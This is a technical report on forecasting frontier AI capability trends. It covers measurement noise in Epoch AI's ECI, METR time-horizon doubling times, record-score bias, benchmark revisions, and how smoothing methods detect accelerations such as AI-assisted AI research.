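The long-run trend is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times and found that it widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But estimated doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.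 Exponential smoothing benefits less from this stability than a line fitted to the whole history, because it gives the newest horizons the most weight.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the log of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability improved steadily, the time horizon would have grown unusually fast while frontier models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

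Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that METR was finding the abilities most relevant to AI research harder to measure.

### Does noise dominate the ECI?

GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026, has an ECI of 158.55, with a 90% interval from 156.10 to 161.24. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 5.14 / 3.29, or about 1.6 points. The trend is 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, so growth is about 0.75 standard errors in a month, 2.2 in a quarter and 9 in a year.

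Growth is a difference between two scores, and the noise in a difference depends on how much error the scores share. If both have a standard error of σ and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

σ√(2(1 − r)).

The table divides the trend growth by this figure, using the standard error for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Time between models | Growth in ECI points | Ratio if errors are independent | Ratio if r = 0.5 | Ratio if r = 0.8 |
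|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| One quarter | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| One year | 14 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 14 |

Measurement noise in the ECI is larger than a month's growth unless the models share more than about 70% of their error variance. Over a quarter or longer, growth is larger even if the models' errors are independent. Noise therefore plausibly dominates monthly changes in the ECI, but not yearly ones. The scores are also too noisy to identify the leading model at any given time. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference well within the error of either score.

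Frontier models' scores probably share errors, because the models take many of the same benchmarks and a faulty or unusual set of questions affects several scores at once. The scale is another source of shared error, because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 and the intervals tend to widen for models further above it. The standard error is about 0.7 points for GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5, and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.

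If the scale were stretched by 10% above GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Pro's score would be about 0.8 points too high and Claude Fable 5's about 1.1 points too high, but the gap between them would be off by less than 0.4 points. This error would do little harm to a forecast of published scores, because it would stretch past and future growth alike.

The scores also fit the trend more closely than independent errors would suggest. The 13 records since September 2024 scatter around Epoch AI's line by about 1.2 points, including release variation. Independent errors as large as the published intervals imply would alone produce a scatter of about 1.5 points. But with only 13 records, a scatter as small as 1.2 points would occur roughly one time in five even if the errors were independent, so this is weak evidence of shared errors.

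Using the observed scatter means we don't have to guess the correlation. If each record has a typical random error of 1.2 points, growth over one month is 0.7 times the noise in the difference between two records. That ratio rises to 2.1 over a quarter and 8.5 over a year.

Better testing could reduce only the part of that scatter that comes from the test. If the correlation between measurement errors were 0.8, release variation would be about 0.9 points, so even perfect tests would reduce the scatter only from 1.2 points to about 0.9. If the correlation were 0.5, release variation would be only about 0.3 points, and better tests could remove most of the scatter.

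## How a series of frontier scores is built

Smoothing and decomposition suit measurements taken at regular intervals on a fixed scale, with both high and low results kept. A frontier series contains only record scores, so a new value appears only when a company releases a better model. Percentage scores also cannot exceed 100%, and testers often revise their questions and scales.

### Records and luck

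Keeping only the highest score biases the series upward, even when the noise is symmetrical. In the invented example below, each quarter one new model comes out and the true level rises by 1 point.

| Quarter | True level | Noise | Score | Record | Record minus true level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | +1 | 102 | 102 | 1 |
| 2 | 102 | −2 | 100 | 102 | 0 |
| 3 | 103 | +3 | 106 | 106 | 3 |
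| 4 | 104 | −1 | 103 | 106 | 2 |
| 5 | 105 | −3 | 102 | 106 | 1 |
| 6 | 106 | +2 | 108 | 108 | 2 |
| 7 | 107 | −1 | 106 | 108 | 1 |
| 8 | 108 | +1 | 109 | 109 | 1 |

The noise averages zero, so the scores are right on average, but the record averages 1.4 points too high. All four models with positive noise set a record, and none of the four with negative noise did.

The bias grows as companies release models more often. Suppose the true level rises by 2 points a quarter, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a typical size of 2 points. Just after a release, the record is on average 0.5 points above the true level with one release a quarter, 1.0 with two and 1.6 with four. If companies went from one release a quarter to four, the record would gain an extra 1.1 points, more than half a quarter's growth, with no change in the pace of real progress.

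Only measurement noise makes a record score overstate a model's ability. If a model scores above the trend because it is unusually good, the record is accurate but still a poor estimate of the trend.

One record on FrontierMath Tier 4, the research-level part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, may have been due to luck. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test had 48 problems, so each was worth 2.1 points. A series of records includes GPT-5 Pro's score and omits Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's, although running both models again could easily have reversed their order.

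Flat stretches cause a different problem, because Holt's method lowers its slope estimate as if progress had slowed, when the next model may simply not be out yet. Suppose the record rises by 4 points once a year and stays flat in between, an average of 1 point a quarter. With α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and a correct starting slope of 1, the slope estimate falls to 0.6 after three flat quarters and rises to 0.9 after the jump.

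A forecaster can avoid both problems by smoothing the scores of all leading models, whether or not they set a record. To forecast the record, the forecaster must then add back the expected luck, because the published record will include it.

### Releases at irregular dates

According to *A Novel First-Order Autoregressive Moving Average Model to Analyze Discrete-Time Series* (2022), analysts handle unevenly spaced time series either by interpolating them into regular series or by treating the values as occasional observations of a process that runs continuously.

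Carrying the last record forward is another way to get a regular series. Suppose a model scores 100 in January and the next record, 112, comes a year later. Carrying the record forward gives quarterly values of 100, 100, 100, 100 and 112. Linear interpolation gives 100, 103, 106, 109 and 112. The interpolated series is a more plausible picture of steady progress, but nobody could have known the April value of 103 until the following January. A backtest that forecasts that January's score from the October value of 109 therefore uses the score it is supposed to predict.

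Both ways of filling the gaps also affect the smoothing weights that software fits. On the interpolated series, each change equals the one before, except when a new record changes the slope, so a large β fits well. On the carried-forward series, most changes are zero and the level jumps at each record, which favours an α close to 1 and little or no trend.

Smoothing can instead use the actual dates. The simplest rule lets the old estimate lose weight at a constant rate over time. If δ is the gap in quarters and α the usual quarterly weight, the new score gets a weight of

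1 − (1 − α)^δ.

*Accurate and Efficient Measurements of IP level Performance to Drive Interface Selection* (2016), a paper on wireless networks, uses a rule of this kind, as does *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015). Wright's 1986 extension takes account of how much data the old estimate contains. If w is the weight the previous score received when it was new, the next score gets

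w / (w + (1 − α)^δ).

The table compares both rules with the Kalman filter, which calculates the best weight for the local level model. The table's figures are for α = 0.5 and a long run of quarterly scores before the gap.

| Time since the last score | Elapsed-time rule | Wright | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| One quarter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One year | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

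The ECI series includes gaps of 16 days and of nearly a year. After a 16-day gap, the elapsed-time rule gives the new score almost no weight, even though a second noisy reading helps average out the noise in the first. Wright's rule handles short gaps well but gives the new score too much weight after a long one.

To include a trend, Wright's version of Holt's method measures the slope per unit of time. It adds δ times the slope to the old level, where δ is the time since the last record, and then updates the slope using the change in level divided by δ. When δ is small, this division magnifies noise. Random variation alone typically makes two ECI records differ by 1.7 points. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a forecast error of that size changes the slope by 0.17 points a quarter if the new record comes a quarter after the last one, but by 0.60 if it comes after 16 days. Grouping releases from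 the same month or quarter reduces this effect.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study of the pace of progress, prepares its data in four ways.

| Version | Contents | Main drawback for forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Every model that beat all earlier ones | Favours lucky scores |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Leaves out other developers and minor variants |
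| Daily maximum | The best score so far, for every day | Gives long-lasting records the most weight |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between records, for every day | Uses the next record before its release |

In a daily version of the ECI series from March 2023 to June 2026, GPT-4 would account for about 30% of the days, although it is only one of 18 records. Interpolation keeps the slope between records but still gives long gaps more weight than short ones. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with all four versions, but those conclusions concern the shape of the whole history. A forecast a few months ahead depends more on the newest values.

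### The ceiling on percentage scores

A straight line fitted to percentage scores eventually passes 100%. Forecasters usually avoid this by extrapolating the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and have no upper limit. Under the ECI formula, steady growth in capability produces steady growth in the log-odds on any one benchmark.

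The table lists successive records on the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI reports Gemini 3 Pro's result in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, GPT-5.2 Pro's in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.4 Pro's in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.5 Pro's result comes from Parse.bot's *epoch.ai API*, which copies the Epoch leaderboard.

| Release | Model | Problems solved, of 48 | Score | Log-odds |
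|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 | 13% | −1.95 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 19% | −1.47 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 31% | −0.79 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 38% | −0.51 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 | 40% | −0.42 |

A least-squares line through the scores rises by 4.3 percentage points a month. A line through the log-odds rises by 0.23 a month. Extending both gives these forecasts:

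| Month | Linear | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 63% | 71% |
| December 2026 | 76% | 83% |
| April 2027 | 93% | 93% |
| August 2027 | 111% | 97% |

The log-odds forecast is higher at first because its curve is steepest around 50%. It then flattens, while the linear forecast passes 100% by June 2027. In September 2026, the two forecasts differ by 8 points, about the same as the 7.1-point standard error of GPT-5.5 Pro's score, so data this noisy could hardly show which curve was right.

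Both forecasts were far too low. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's Tier 4 score as 98%. But that score is on a version of the test updated on 12 June 2026. The update corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

If about 40% of the original problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them, the highest possible score was about 60%, not 100%. GPT-5.5 Pro's 40% was then two-thirds of the maximum. Dividing all five scores by 0.6 and repeating the calculation changes the September forecast a great deal:

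| Assumed highest score on the old test | Linear | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 71% |
| 67% | 95% | 88% |
| 60% | 105% | 91.5% |

The assumed ceiling makes a bigger difference than the choice between the two curves, but a forecaster in April 2026 did not know what it was. The first public sign came on 11 May, when Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By March, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once, which showed only that the ceiling was at least 42%. The forecaster could have tried several ceilings and reported the range of forecasts.

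The log-odds forecast with a 60% ceiling comes fairly close to the actual score, but five noisy records are too few to show that the method works. The scores also come from different setups. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. In November 2025 it gave models in its standard software ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). It counted three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. In January 2026 it fixed faults affecting two problems and adjusted earlier scores. OpenAI, not Epoch AI, reported Astra's result.

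Log-odds also become too sensitive to single answers near the ceiling. On a test of about 40 problems, a score of 98% means one wrong answer. A second wrong answer would lower the log-odds by 0.7, which is more than two months of growth at either fitted pace, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds. After Astra, the Tier 4 series can show almost no further progress even if models keep improving, so a forecaster who wants to continue it has to connect it to a harder test.

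### Joining tests into one scale

Item response models, the statistical family that includes the ECI, connect tests through AI models that have taken more than one of them. Suppose two tests both have a steepness of 0.2 in the ECI formula. Model A scores 80% on the easy test, which puts it ln(4) / 0.2 = 6.9 points above that test's difficulty, and 20% on the hard test, which puts it 6.9 points below that one's. The hard test is therefore 13.9 points harder. If model B scores 50% on the easy test and model C scores 50% on the hard one, C is 13.9 points more capable than B, even though B and C have no test in common.

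An error in the link affects every comparison that relies on it. If model A had scored 25% on the hard test instead of 20%, the gap between B and C would shrink to 12.4 points. On a test with 100 questions, that five-point difference in A's score is slightly more than one standard error. Real indexes use many links, which averages out some of these errors. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

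The newest benchmarks are linked least reliably to the others, because few models do well on them at first and scores near zero give little information about how difficult a test is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. That can also distort the estimated capability of the newest models, because they take the hardest tests.

The formula also affects the measured rate of progress, because a different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between their scores. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on the exam benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the log-odds scale, a one-unit difference on the old test corresponded to 0.98 units on the new one, as if the new test had shifted every score by about the same amount. On raw percentages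 the figure was 1.31, and on logarithms of the scores it was 1.98. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options, so the comparison can't show which scale is correct.

### Revisions to METR's time horizon

A similar problem arises when testers revise a benchmark. Costa linked versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the METR time horizon using seven models measured on both. On a log scale, the fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same factor. The fitted slope means that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months.

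The new horizons were generally within METR's old confidence intervals, but small differences that follow a pattern can still tilt the trend in this way.

The tilt matters most when a forecaster joins the two versions. If they multiply the old horizons by a constant so that the series meet at one model, growth before the join will be about 17% too low on the new scale. Progress will then seem to speed up at the join, and a smoothing method will gradually raise its slope. Converting the old horizons with Costa's slope avoids this artificial break but leaves the old growth rate uncertain. Across the 95% interval, the seven-month doubling time becomes 5.0 to 6.9 months.

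Seven models are too few for a conclusive comparison. Costa calculates that this sample could reliably detect only tilts of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% tilt would take about 31 models. The method also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would normally make the fitted slope too low, but the two versions share many tasks, so their errors are probably correlated and the direction of the bias is unclear.

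Even one version of the time horizon may not have evenly spaced units. In their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes humans goes from 2 to 30 minutes. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve shared by all models. The curve predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

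A hypothetical example shows the effect on a trend. Suppose ability grows steadily and the horizon normally doubles every seven months. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, or about 27 months. If difficulty rises with task length only a quarter as fast in this range, the same increase takes about seven months. A forecaster who extended the slope from that period would predict later growth at four times the normal rate.

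METR's published series seems less affected by this than the example suggests. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those estimates almost matched the log horizons from a version of METR's straight-line method. A trend fitted to these horizons may therefore track ability well, even if the horizons are inaccurate measures of human working time.

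Long horizons are harder to interpret because the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and if the horizon doubled every seven months, the frontier would reach 39 hours a year later. The task set can't show whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours.

### Backtests on revised scores

A backtest should use only what forecasters knew at the time. This is difficult with the ECI because new results can change the scores of old models, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Today's score for a 2024 model therefore depends partly on tests and models from 2025 and 2026.

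This usually makes old forecasts look more accurate than they could have been. Suppose a new model's first published score has a typical error of 1.5 points that later data correct, and a forecast has another 2 points of typical error from other sources. If the errors are independent, the forecast's typical error is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points. A backtest that starts from the corrected score would show an error of only 2 points, 20% less. An interval based on that smaller error would be too narrow for a forecast made today, because the newest score has not yet been corrected.

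Revisions also help some forecasting methods more than others. Later data tend to improve the accuracy of the newest models' scores most, because those models have taken the fewest tests. Persistence forecasts and smoothing methods with a large α rely heavily on these scores, so they gain more from the corrections than a line fitted to the whole history does. A backtest on revised scores could therefore favour a method that would do worse in real use.

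Epoch AI backtested its curves on scores of this kind. Its first fits to the ECI used models released up to June 2024, but the scores for those models came from Epoch's archive in 2026. The ECI's units are set using GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. This does no harm, but later estimates of benchmark difficulty can change the shape of the series.

Revising a single benchmark can cause the same problem. Epoch AI rescored only some notable models on the corrected FrontierMath, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose, while rankings stayed broadly similar. A backtest on the corrected scores would assume that forecasters in 2025 already knew which problems were faulty, and it would include fewer models.

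Because economic statistics are revised, economists keep a dated copy of each release and backtest each forecast on the copy available at the time. Forecasters of AI scores can do the same with saved copies of the index, or they can refit the index for each forecast date using only the test results published by then. A forecaster who refits the index still has to choose a formula and a set of benchmarks, and may choose them knowing how the series turned out.

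## When the rate of progress changes

Smoothing methods assume that the trend changes little over the forecast horizon. That assumption failed in 2024, when several measures of AI progress began to rise faster, and METR argues that progress has sped up again in 2026.

### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with an added GPT-3.5 result, and the second was the logarithm of the METR time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from answers to individual questions in several tests. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML, where a model has five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

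| Curve | Formula, with t in years | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a single break | A new pace from some date |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
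| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth in proportion to past growth |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

The time horizon is already on a log scale here, so an exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI backtested each curve, adding one observation at a time. The first cutoff date was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for the time horizon. Before running the comparison, the researchers chose errors within six months of the cutoff as their main measure. They also dropped observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether the ranking changed.

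Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the study could not determine the new growth rate.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent training at the restricted conditions WeirdML imposes. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use those checks in training, so a forecaster can't assume that progress on other skills sped up as well.

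The winning curve benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI estimated the curves from past data only, but it decided in 2026 which curves to test, when everyone knew about the break. In June 2024 nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models' scores, because OpenAI released the first of these models that September. So although the result is good evidence that the pace changed, it only weakly supports the claim that anyone could have forecast the change.

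### How large the break was

Using September 2026 data, Epoch AI estimated the two rates more precisely, finding growth of 14 ECI points a year among record-setting reasoning models and 6 among non-reasoning ones. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other. That gap equals about nine months of growth at the non-reasoning rate.

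The lower rate depends heavily on one model. Epoch AI's non-reasoning line is fitted to ten record scores, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Without GPT-4, whose record stood for almost a year, the line rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and reasoning models appear to improve about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models instead of 2.2 times.

The date and cause of the break are uncertain. Non-reasoning models gained 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, so the frontier may have sped up months before reasoning models arrived. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been an exceptional release that made 2023 look slower than it was. Epoch AI is also cautious about the cause, noting that developers also expanded reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful answers) and let models use more computing power per answer in the same few months.

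### METR's doubling times

The time horizon shows a similar change of pace, and the estimate depends on both the starting date and the set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the original tasks with the enlarged set:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
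| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row of the enlarged set uses their old scores.)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. The three rates in the last column give projected horizons of 44, 83 and 206 hours a year later.

Part of the acceleration comes from the new tasks. They lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set follows a slightly different trend because its task difficulties are distributed differently. A correction in March 2026 made the line less steep. METR fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than older ones, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling or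 six weeks of growth at the 131-day doubling time.

The slow rise in difficulty that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain all of the faster growth, because growth was also fast above 30 minutes. On the enlarged task set, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling times could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times would then understate how long those tasks are, and recent growth would look slower than it was.

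Observers were slow to recognise the faster pace. In August 2025, eleven months after the first reasoning models, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The post described this as perhaps 50% faster than before, but not a very large jump. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run pace implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but raised the forecast to 24 hours because it was unclear whether the recent, faster pace was real.

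Estimates have since settled at around four months, the figure given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The summary adds that METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found continued exponential growth in some abilities. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

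### Plateau, steady growth or acceleration

Progress can also slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, measured in minutes rather than logarithms. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then slows and levels off. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth had already begun to slow.

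A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time put the best models of spring and summer 2025 at about 100 minutes, so the fitted ceiling was above three hours.

The sigmoid fitted the 15 horizons much better than METR's exponential curve, with a typical error of 5 minutes against 18. But an error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, because their horizons are the longest. An error of half of GPT-4's horizon is less than 3 minutes, while an error of a tenth of a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes. METR fitted its curve to logarithms, so both the older and newer models affected the fit. The 13-minute difference is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, since METR's original interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

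Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They model capability as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. When one levels off, the other can keep growth going for a while, but once both near their plateaus, only a new breakthrough can sustain it. Their fit puts the inflection point of base models in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. They present the exercise as a demonstration that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

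METR argues that this sigmoid, also called a logistic curve, is a poor choice until growth visibly slows. The early part of the curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

Later models went far above the simple sigmoid. Claude Opus 4.5 was not among the paper's 15 models, though METR had published its 289-minute horizon seven weeks before the paper's date. Its interval was wide enough to include a three-hour ceiling, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the first model released after the analysis exceeded the forecast.

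The two-part version predicted a later slowdown, starting in mid-2026, but the ECI shows no sign of one. The record score rose from 162 in June to 174 in November, and Epoch AI's change of method accounts for only about one point of that rise.

Ruling out an early plateau still leaves several possible futures. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian model, which gives probabilities for a range of curves. The analysis estimates each task's difficulty separately and lets ability follow one of four shapes over time. All four fit the existing results about equally well, but they reach long horizons at very different dates:

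| Shape of ability over time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months at the first threshold and by 31 months at the second. For a forecast a few months ahead, the choice between them matters much less. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own figure. That interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

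Some forecasters therefore look for a cause that would end the trend. *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power.

For anyone without such an explanation, Astral Codex Ten proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version used there, a trend that is T years old has a t / (T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years.

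The result depends on when the trend began. If the current trend began in September 2024, it was about 2.25 years old in December 2026. The chance of a change is then 18% within six months and 31% within a year. The chance that the trend lasts another quarter is 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%, which corresponds to a damping factor of φ = 0.9.

However, damping assumes that growth stops when a trend ends, and the 2024 trend was followed by faster growth. Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of the next change, so it supports wider intervals more clearly than a lower central forecast.

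### How late smoothing notices a break

In Holt's method, a larger β makes the slope estimate respond sooner to a real change in the rate of progress, but also makes it more sensitive to noise.

Suppose a score has been rising by 1.75 points a quarter and the pace doubles to 3.5, the recent pace of the ECI. The table shows how Holt's method responds with α = 0.5, no noise and a correct slope estimate before the change. The last two columns show how far a year-ahead forecast falls below the eventual score.

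| Quarters since the change | Estimated slope, β = 0.1 | Estimated slope, β = 0.4 | Shortfall, β = 0.1 | Shortfall, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 | −0.5 |

The slope estimate takes three quarters to cover more than half the change when β = 0.4, and eight quarters when β = 0.1. Eight quarters is more than half the length of the quarterly ECI series. After two years, the estimate with β = 0.4 slightly overshoots, which is why its shortfall is negative.

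The larger weight makes forecasts less accurate when the pace is steady. If each quarterly score has independent noise of 1.2 points, that noise alone gives the year-ahead forecast a typical error of 1.0 point with β = 0.1 and 1.8 points with β = 0.4. The larger weight still gives a lower average squared error if a change of this size happens more often than about once in 30 years. On the ECI, a small β therefore protects against noise, which is a smaller risk than responding slowly to a change in pace.

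In a noisier series, with noise of 5 points, the typical errors become 4.1 and 7.5 points, and the larger β is the better choice only if such changes happen roughly every two years. When noise dominates, a forecaster has to accept detecting changes slowly or find evidence outside the series.

A jump in the level causes a different error, because Holt's method treats part of the jump as faster growth. If the score jumps by 4.7 points, the gap between Epoch AI's two lines in September 2024, while the slope stays the same, the year-ahead forecast becomes up to 4.7 points too high with β = 0.4 and up to 1.6 points too high with β = 0.1. In 2024 the level jumped and growth also sped up, so this error would have improved the forecast with a large β.

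Outside information can shorten the delay. A forecaster who learns that developers have adopted a new training method can raise β for a few quarters, or restart the level and slope estimates from the first models that use it. The risk is that the forecaster will do this for every launch that a company calls a breakthrough.

### One model above the trend

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but the company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed the score to more computing power and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

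A single score is seldom enough to tell whether a deviation from the trend is noise. Suppose scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and a forecaster gives each new model a 5% chance of marking a lasting jump of 3 points. If a model scores 2 points above the trend, the chance that it marks a jump rises to only 13%. If the next model is also 2 points above the old trend, the chance rises to 30%, and a third such model raises it to 55%. If the second model instead falls back to the trend, the chance drops below 1%.

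DeepMind's explanation adds information that the scores lack. If extra computing power raised the score, the deviation would not be measurement noise, but it could be either a lasting jump or the start of faster growth. If a 2-point deviation is a lasting jump, every later forecast rises by 2 points. If it is the first quarter of growth that is 2 points a quarter faster, the forecast for a year later rises by 10 points.

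A one-off increase in computing power suggests a jump in scores, while computing power that keeps growing faster than before suggests a new slope. The company's account soon became less clear: The News International reported in November 2026 that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That would be a reason to expect faster growth to continue.

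### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI models help researchers build better models, the better models help them even more, and each generation can arrive sooner or bring a larger gain. Growth then accelerates, and the acceleration does not average out over time as noise does. Suppose the ECI's slope rose from 3.5 to 7 points a quarter over a year and kept rising by the same amount each year. With α = 0.5, Holt's one-quarter-ahead forecasts would eventually be 4.4 points too low with β = 0.4, and 17.5 points too low with β = 0.1.

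*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public evidence relies largely on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, including scores for unreleased models. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up.

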